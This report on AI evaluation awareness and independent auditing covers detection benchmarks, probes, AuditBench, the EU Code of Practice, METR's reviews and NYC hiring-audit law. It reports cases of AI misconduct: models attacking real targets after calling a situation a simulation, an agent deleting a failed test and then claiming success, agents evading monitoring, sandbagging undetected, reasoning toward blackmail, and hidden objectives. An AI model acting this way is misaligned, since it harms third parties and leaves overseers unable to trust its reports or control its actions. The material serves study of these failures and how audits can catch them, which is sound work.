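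The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 conversations, 413 of them from tests. It asked each model up to five questions about each conversation and scored the conversation by the share of "test" answers. It then calculated each model's AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen test conversation higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each commercial family had the highest AUROC in that family.

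This measures what a model can recognise when asked, so it gives little evidence of how often the model thinks about tests unprompted. The question itself may arouse suspicion, and a model could answer it dishonestly. The choice of real conversations also affects the results, because their scores depend partly on which model wrote them. This accounted for 11.25% of the variation in those scores, enough to change the ranking of the models under test. An assessor can still use the method to check which scenarios look artificial before relying on them.

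Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can also count the remarks in it about being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did this for Astra in six environments meant to reveal deception or sabotage. Such counts are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also rise for fairly trivial reasons. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these remarks than Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic attributed the rise more to extra refusals, and to how the model phrased them, than to a large change in how it reasons about tests.

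Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of awareness in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while producing text. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigating model with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to "a concrete choice or action" (Anthropic, quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

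| Model | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Remarks about a test, in Apollo's environments | 41.1%; 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort |
| GPT-5.5 | The same, at the effort that gave Astra 41.1% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Remarks about a test, in replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 43% |
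| Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | The same | 36%, 35% and 32% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs that the model suspected a test | About 29% |

A buyer can't use these figures to rank Astra against Mythos 5.2, because the companies counted different things in different tests. Astra's rate alone varies fivefold with the test and the reasoning effort. Comparisons within a company are more informative, and suggest that awareness is increasing. But as cheema complains, the 43% for Mythos 5.2 comes with almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even of whether the behaviour got better or worse.

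### What recognition does to behaviour

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and some experiments support this. Li and colleagues cite several in which strengthening or weakening a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. When Anthropic weakened these signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour became more common, so the original results had partly depended on awareness. In a later Claude model, the same kind of intervention made the model mention testing less often but had little effect on misbehaviour.

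Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes Google DeepMind work in which Gemini often recognised invented scenarios as artificial. When it took one for a puzzle or a hacking game, it was more likely to act unethically, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the intended solution.

A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

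The institute then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A remark such as "this is only a simulation" may therefore be closer to an excuse than to a belief, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model makes such remarks. That seems right, since a tester who discarded those runs would have lost the best warning of the July incident.

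A model's behaviour in a test may depend more on what it thinks the test is for than on whether it notices it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective substantially improved its results, and telling it an incorrect one substantially worsened them.

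A small experiment on a newer model fits this pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line cut it only from 57% to 53%. The line both announces a test and hints at what the test measures. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, so peralice calls the result tentative.

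*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, a 2026 study of Indic languages, cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that remarks about being tested have limited influence on behaviour. It also notes that the earlier studies it reviews used only English, which is a serious gap for anyone assessing a product sold across the EU.

An assessor therefore can't subtract a standard amount from a good score to allow for awareness, and has to measure the effect for each model and test. Even experts with good access can disagree about the effect. The newer models that the institute and Anthropic tested after the July incident behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

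### More realistic tests and tests from real use

One remedy is to make the test harder to recognise. For the age-discrimination test, the developer could rewrite the invented café owner's tidy notes to include the abbreviations, typing errors and irrelevant details of a real message, and have the conversation cover other business first.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried something similar with Petri, an automated auditor, by giving it system prompts, tool definitions and code from real products. The audits' average "realism win rate", a measure of how hard they are to tell from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested model's cheating rate did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic audits, but the improved ones were still fairly easy to recognise, so a model that behaves well only when observed could have behaved well in both.

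A tester can also correct only the unrealistic details that a model mentions. In another revision of Petri, Anthropic repeatedly adjusted the scenarios until models remarked less often on being tested. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence yet of how much.

Tests built from real use are better suited to a model that may recognise when it is being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. Another model simulated the replies from software tools. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra received about 57% fewer, so openly stated awareness does not explain the improvement.

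The replays differed detectably from the real conversations. OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The method also covers only what people have already asked for, so a developer about to sell its chatbot to recruitment agencies for the first time has no recruitment conversations to replay.

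Some situations are too dangerous to observe in real use and can only be simulated. After the July incident, the UK AI Security Institute built a fully simulated version of it to test Astra. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. The institute is running further experiments to find out.

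Once a product is on sale, its behaviour in real use can serve as a check. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the conversion was complete. These agents had no artificial scenario to recognise, but the researchers could study only failures that had already happened.

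### Written reasoning and earlier training stages

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal why it behaved well. If the chatbot recommends the oldest applicant because she has the most experience, that is better evidence than if it recommends her because "this looks like a bias test". OpenAI uses a model to look for cases where thoughts about grading or monitoring seem to have led to the good behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this is an interpretation of the text and can't establish what caused the behaviour.

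The method works only while the model's reasoning is informative, and that reasoning has become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning and more able to control what it writes there. It can also do considerably more than they could without writing out any reasoning. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. Most of these evasion results come from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so but not that it tends to without being told.

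Keeping only the runs in which the model does not mention a test does not solve the problem. Anthropic chose the main case studies in one of its audit reports this way, but considered the absence of such remarks far from sufficient. The selection can also distort the sample. In the age test, the model might most easily recognise the scenarios that give it the most reason to discriminate. Excluding those would leave the conversations in which it had the least reason to do so.

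A developer can also compare versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Suppose age-based advice falls from 5% to zero during training, while remarks about tests rise from 10% to 60%. The model may have learned to treat applicants fairly, or to recognise questions about fairness. If the advice had disappeared before the remarks began to increase, the first explanation would be more plausible.

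According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic saw Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of remarks about being evaluated rise from 20% to 80% during training. Removing such remarks from the training examples may not prevent the increase. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a short training run in which researchers filtered them out at an early stage and awareness still increased. Usually only the developer has the versions of a model saved during training, and so much changes between them that comparing them can suggest an explanation but seldom prove one.

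### Probes and other internal evidence

If a model's words may be uninformative, an assessor can try to examine its activations. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. For activations a₁, a₂ and so on, the probe calculates

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

and flags an answer if the score exceeds a threshold. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score separates the two groups of examples as well as possible. Researchers have also built probes for evaluation awareness that work on several families of models with downloadable weights.

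Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators should ask for such evidence because a model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model without one. They think behavioural tests are often adequate for demographic bias and other moderate risks, but not for ruling out a hidden objective. They cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

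Those figures are impressive, but if deception were rare, most flags would be false alarms, as with an imperfect grader. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive and the probe caught 95 of them, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. An investigator could still use the flags to decide which answers to examine first.

A probe can also learn to detect role-play instead of deception if all its deceptive training examples come from role-play. It therefore needs testing on examples that differ from its training data, ideally including deception that nobody scripted, and such examples are hard to find. Seth and Sankarapu say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone, and that independent evaluators usually lack the access to weights and activations that probes require.

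Changing a model's internal activity can provide stronger evidence than only reading it. If researchers suppress the internal pattern they associate with awareness of being tested and the model starts to discriminate, that awareness was probably helping to prevent discrimination in the original test. If nothing changes, either awareness made no difference or the researchers suppressed the wrong pattern.

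### Experiments with known hidden behaviour

Researchers can test auditors by giving them a model with a problem the researchers already know about. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had a hidden objective of producing whatever automated scorers rate highly, including things users would not want. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective.

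Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used interpretability tools, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. The game supports giving auditors more access, but because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, it does not establish which helped more. Seth and Sankarapu nevertheless cite the result in favour of interpretability. Four teams are also too few for a reliable success rate.

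In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately underperformed. Sheshadri and colleagues note that auditors who could only exchange messages with those models could not identify them. Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent. It consists of 56 models based on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to particular laws. The models seldom admit to the behaviour when asked. The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examines a model with one of 13 sets of tools, then makes ten guesses at what the behaviour is. It succeeds if any guess is right.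 It gets 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus another model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

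Internal tools helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all sets of tools. No tool improved on ordinary conversation there by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the agent less successful.

Sheshadri and colleagues call one reason for this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can produce good evidence when tested alone and still fail to help the investigator agent. Often the agent didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a basic text-completion tool, the agent never tried it. Some tools also misled the agent. The adjustment for honesty, for instance, made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. In other runs, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.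 Petri's summaries of one model plainly described how it grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for a tendency to agree with users.

A tool can help an auditing agent find more problems. For the models sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts in one group of runs that used ordinary conversation. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into parts that people can often interpret. The tool had picked up patterns related to regulation and criticism of governments, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. An assessor should still be wary of a vendor that advertises a tool's accuracy without evidence that auditors find more problems when they use it.

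These success rates also help to show how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean audit is

0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5%

At the hardest group's success rate of 22.2%, the remaining chance is about 8%, so the audit has hardly changed the estimate. Repeating it with the same tools would help less than this formula suggests, because a second attempt tends to miss the same things. The agent also knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model has to decide whether there is a problem at all.

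### How far the research models resemble ordinary ones

It isn't clear whether these rates would be higher or lower for ordinary models. The AuditBench models each acquired one narrow behaviour in a short extra training run, which tends to leave traces inside the network that are fairly easy to read. A tendency that develops gradually over months of training may be more diffuse and so harder to find. The models also play a fictional assistant, and the main results all come from one base model.

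However, the researchers trained their models to resist questioning, and an ordinary model with a bad tendency may not try to hide it. Mythos 5, for example, wrote its reasons for attacking real people in text that investigators could read. The investigating agent was also a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best reproduces how hard future models will be to audit, and they recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways. An auditor who has tested a tool only on the easiest of these models should report that along with the success rate.

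### What an assessor should record

Suppose the chatbot's reasoning in the age test mentions a possible test in 1,230 of the 3,000 clean conversations, or 41%. If the developer counts only the other 1,770, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. The developer should report both figures. The second does not fully correct for test awareness, because the remaining conversations may be less tempting and may include some in which the chatbot recognised the test without mentioning it.

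The rest of the record should let a reader judge how hard the assessor looked:

- Signs of awareness: how often they appeared, how the assessor searched for them, and what the model thought the test was for. If violations were more or less common in those runs, the record should give both rates.
- Bad behaviour in runs where the model called the situation a simulation, counted as violations and also listed separately.
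- Every method tried, including those that found nothing, and how each had performed on models with known hidden behaviour.
- The conditions of the work, such as the exact version of the model, the days available, and whether the assessor could see its reasoning, activations, training data or earlier versions.
- What stayed untested, such as other languages, very long conversations, particular kinds of user, or awareness that the model didn't express.

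Apollo was candid about the limits of its tests on Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo reported that it had three days for testing, could see the model's reasoning on two of them, and found a high rate of evaluation awareness. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

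## Getting an independent audit and judging its worth

Apollo had three days with Astra, far less than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to meet the Code. But unlike the European Commission, which can demand more, a private auditor usually gets only the time, information and version of the model that the developer agrees to provide.

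Often no law requires an outside audit. Under the AI Act, the company that sells the CV-screening tool can assess it alone. A cautious customer might still insist on an audit, and employers in New York City have to obtain one for certain hiring tools. Auditors of AI models don't need a licence like the one accountants need, so the buyer has to judge the auditor as well as the result.

### What the Code gives outside evaluators

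The Code has separate terms for testing before and after a model's release. Before release, Appendix 3.5 requires the developer to have independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own testing. To be independent, evaluators must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and must reach their conclusions free of its control. They also need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

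In Appendix 3.4, Samwald and colleagues list what evaluators receive: adequate time, computing power, engineering support, the model specification, relevant training data and earlier test results. Evaluators may also need the model's written reasoning and its activations. Developers provide much of this only "as appropriate", so one that doesn't want to share activations can argue that a particular test doesn't need them.

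Evaluators should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Developers often have a "helpful-only" version, which follows requests that the released model would refuse. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help plan a cyberattack needs this version, because a refusal reveals little about ability. The helpful-only version is less useful for investigating values. It may rank job applicants by age when the released model would not, so an evaluator studying discrimination needs to test the released version too.

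The Code allows two exemptions from outside testing before release. One applies if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The other covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This second exemption is partly circular for propensities, because it depends on what the developer knows, and outside evaluators are among the people most likely to discover a dangerous difference.

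After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires the developer to give an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released versions, the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards, and any reasoning the model writes out. The developer must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators. It may not train its models on the evaluators' questions or the answers without permission, which keeps the tests useful for the next model. The "similarly safe or safer" exemption also applies here.

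The developer also promises not to retaliate against evaluators, such as by suing them or closing their accounts, for testing the model or publishing what they find. This protection applies as long as they don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. Evaluators have to follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. The developer could still quietly favour gentler evaluators next time, although published selection criteria make this harder to hide.

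### Four levels of assurance

An audit described as independent can involve a week of sending messages to a chatbot or months of reading internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the company or its model is.

| Level | What the auditor works with | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
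|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public access, for a limited time; much of the information comes from the company | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, assuming that the company's information is accurate | Best current practice; the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | More internal information, and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
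| AAL-3 | Deeper access across the company, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Much the same as AAL-2, but with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that are meant to withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

At the first level, an auditor testing the CV-screening tool runs thousands of paired CVs through a copy that the vendor supplies, then reports the scores. If the vendor had specially prepared that copy for the audit, the auditor probably wouldn't find out. At the second level, the auditor might also interview the engineers, read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and compare the copy's behaviour with logs from the product. Deceiving the auditor would then be harder and riskier.

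Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as the starting point for all frontier developers because some audits already reach it. They recommend the second for the companies closest to the state of the art, where a hidden failure could do the most harm. They recommend auditing the whole company because a model's risks also depend on security, computing hardware and how managers make decisions, and because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. The hacking incidents of July 2026, for example, happened during the developers' own testing.

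The two upper levels are out of reach for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to establish that the model being examined is the one in use, that the logs are complete and that the company has no undisclosed models. Records of how the company allocated its computing power could help, since a secret training run would use a lot of it, but the auditor would then have to verify those records. The company would also have to let the auditor do this without exposing its trade secrets or making the model easier to steal. Brundage and colleagues call for research on such methods and for early trials at the leading companies.

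Better access doesn't guarantee a better result, and some internal tools made the AI investigator in AuditBench less successful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

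In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous rating was "very low", as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

The argument has eight claims. The first is about capability: the models are unlikely to be able to do much harm covertly. The next three are about propensity. Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about will probably cause little harm, that severe misalignment affecting a model's conduct in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that harm from misalignment limited to certain contexts is low. Two more claims are about safeguards that would probably prevent a catastrophe. The last two are that Anthropic considered the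 right threats and that probably nobody made a model misaligned on purpose.

METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. METR based the review solely on the internal version of the report and described it as relatively lightweight. So METR assessed whether Anthropic's written evidence supported the report's conclusion, and didn't run new tests on the models.

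METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of their alignment training or the company's safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

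Some simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how little such an agreement implies about a model's values. Suppose a catastrophe requires that the model is able to cause one covertly, that it has a tendency to do so, and that the safeguards fail. If the first has a probability of 1%, the second 10% and the third 50%, the combined risk is

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

Even if the model were certain to have the tendency and the company had no safeguards, the risk could not exceed 1%. A reviewer who is sure of the first number can therefore accept a low overall rating while knowing almost nothing about the other two. If the first number is 40% for the next model, the risk becomes 2%, forty times as high, although the model's values and the safeguards are no worse. The headline "METR agrees that the risk is low" would have been accurate for the October review, but it would have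 misled a buyer who wanted to know about the models' values.

The criticism concerns how much the evidence could rule out. It doesn't establish that the models were misaligned, either. METR drew the same distinction in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion, but partly because of its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake that a reader of the public summary would struggle to detect.

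Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter the conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but less so about such arrangements in general, because the public may never learn that a vetoed review existed. Published reviews may therefore be more favourable than the full set.

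### New terms of access

Anthropic changed its terms five days before that review appeared, so the change isn't a reply to METR's criticisms. The risk report itself comes closest to a reply, listing as limitations that the models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. It explained that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and share reasoned conclusions.

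Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk teams, according to Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content.

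The first results came out on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

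So METR saw much more in November than in October, while the public saw less of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned against this kind of outcome in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view, because otherwise they can't tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Cotra would prefer evaluators to choose and investigate their own questions.

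Anthropic's reason for the redactions has merit, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. That reason should apply less often to evidence about values, because knowing how often a model falsified data, or how it treated applicants of different ages, gives a competitor little help in building a stronger model. A company that redacts such results should have to explain why in more detail.

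### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes as one of the world's first laws to require independent bias audits of algorithmic systems. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer that uses an automated tool to evaluate candidates who live in the city must commission an audit every year, publish a summary on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

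The required audit is narrow. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require these calculations for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can comply with the audit law by publishing that result, though it may still face liability under other laws.

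Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices.

The more serious problem is that visitors to the other 373 employers' websites can't tell whether those employers are breaking the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a score that recruiters weigh with other factors may fall outside the law unless it counts for more than any other factor or can override their judgement. Wright and colleagues concluded that employers have almost complete discretion over whether the law applies to them. Each of the 373 may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law.

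An employer also has a reason not to audit a tool when it is unclear whether the law covers it. Publishing a poor impact ratio gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim, while deciding that the tool is exempt has no consequences unless an official asks about it.

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, with 13 recommendations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews. The agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found 17 potential cases in the same group, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

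According to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Relying on complaints has the same weakness, because candidates who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

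Better auditors would not have fixed these problems. To make mandatory audits work, lawmakers could require every employer above a certain size to file a short public statement saying whether it uses software to rank or score candidates, and why it considers any such tool exempt. Regulators could then check a random sample of the exemptions, and failing to file a statement would itself be a violation.

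### Who pays and who chooses

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, who may therefore worry about losing the next contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that measured the effect of this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own environmental auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory's pollution was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

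The same remedy could work for AI audits. However, the researchers changed several things at once, and a judgement about a model's values is much harder to repeat than a smoke measurement. Developers could pay into a common fund that a separate body distributes to auditors. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the audited company explored urgently. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from an AI company. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies.

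An auditor can depend on AI companies for more than money. METR lists access and tokens (free use of their models) among the things AI companies have provided. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot be such a check, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

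METR has repeatedly said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. But METR can be candid and still lack power. Gyges is right that it has access only as long as Anthropic consents, and if Anthropic withdrew the laptops, METR could do little but complain publicly. A government evaluator with legal powers, such as those of the EU's AI Office, is in a stronger position, though it may have less expertise. The new arrangement also may not meet the Code's definition of independence, since evaluators who work in a company's offices and on its equipment arguably depend on it operationally.

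A company that can choose among auditors can also shop for a good result. Suppose a hiring tool has a real fault that any one auditor would miss 30% of the time. If the vendor quietly engages four auditors whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one gives the tool a clean report is

1 − 0.70^4 ≈ 0.76, or 76%

A vendor could commission four audits and publish only one. Standard terms of engagement, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would make this harder. A public register that lists each audit before it starts would probably do more, because readers could see that the other three were never published.

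A vendor can get a good report more easily by narrowing the audit's scope. It can ask for an audit of bias by sex in English-language CVs, receive a clean result, and advertise the tool as "independently audited" even if it disadvantages older applicants whose CVs are in Polish. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and widen the scope when they find a problem. The company could correct factual errors in the draft but not influence the conclusions.

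### Audits that go out of date

A sound audit can become misleading within weeks. If the vendor of the CV-screening tool replaces the underlying language model every four months, an audit done just after a replacement describes the current tool for only four months, but an employer in New York could still rely on it for the other eight months of the year. Smaller changes, such as rewriting the system prompt or switching off a filter to reduce costs, can also make an audit misleading.

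Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions under which their findings hold, and that a finding should lapse automatically when one of those conditions fails. They would periodically review what changes slowly, such as management and safety culture, in depth, conduct a new review after a major release or serious incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes daily. For the hiring tool, an automated check could rerun the paired CVs every night and alert the auditor when the gap between groups exceeds an agreed limit. The vendor should not know which CVs are in the test.

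When an audit's conclusion depends on a model's limited capabilities, it is especially important to state clearly when that conclusion expires. METR's October agreement with Anthropic concerned the models Anthropic had in July, and the company has since released more capable ones. An auditor can name the capability that would change the conclusion, such as working unnoticed for a whole day in a company's network, and the test that would detect it.

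### Questions to put to an audit report

A reader who has only the published report can still learn a lot from which of the following questions it answers, and how.

- Who chose and paid the auditor, and could the company have stopped publication? Did it engage anyone else to examine the same thing?
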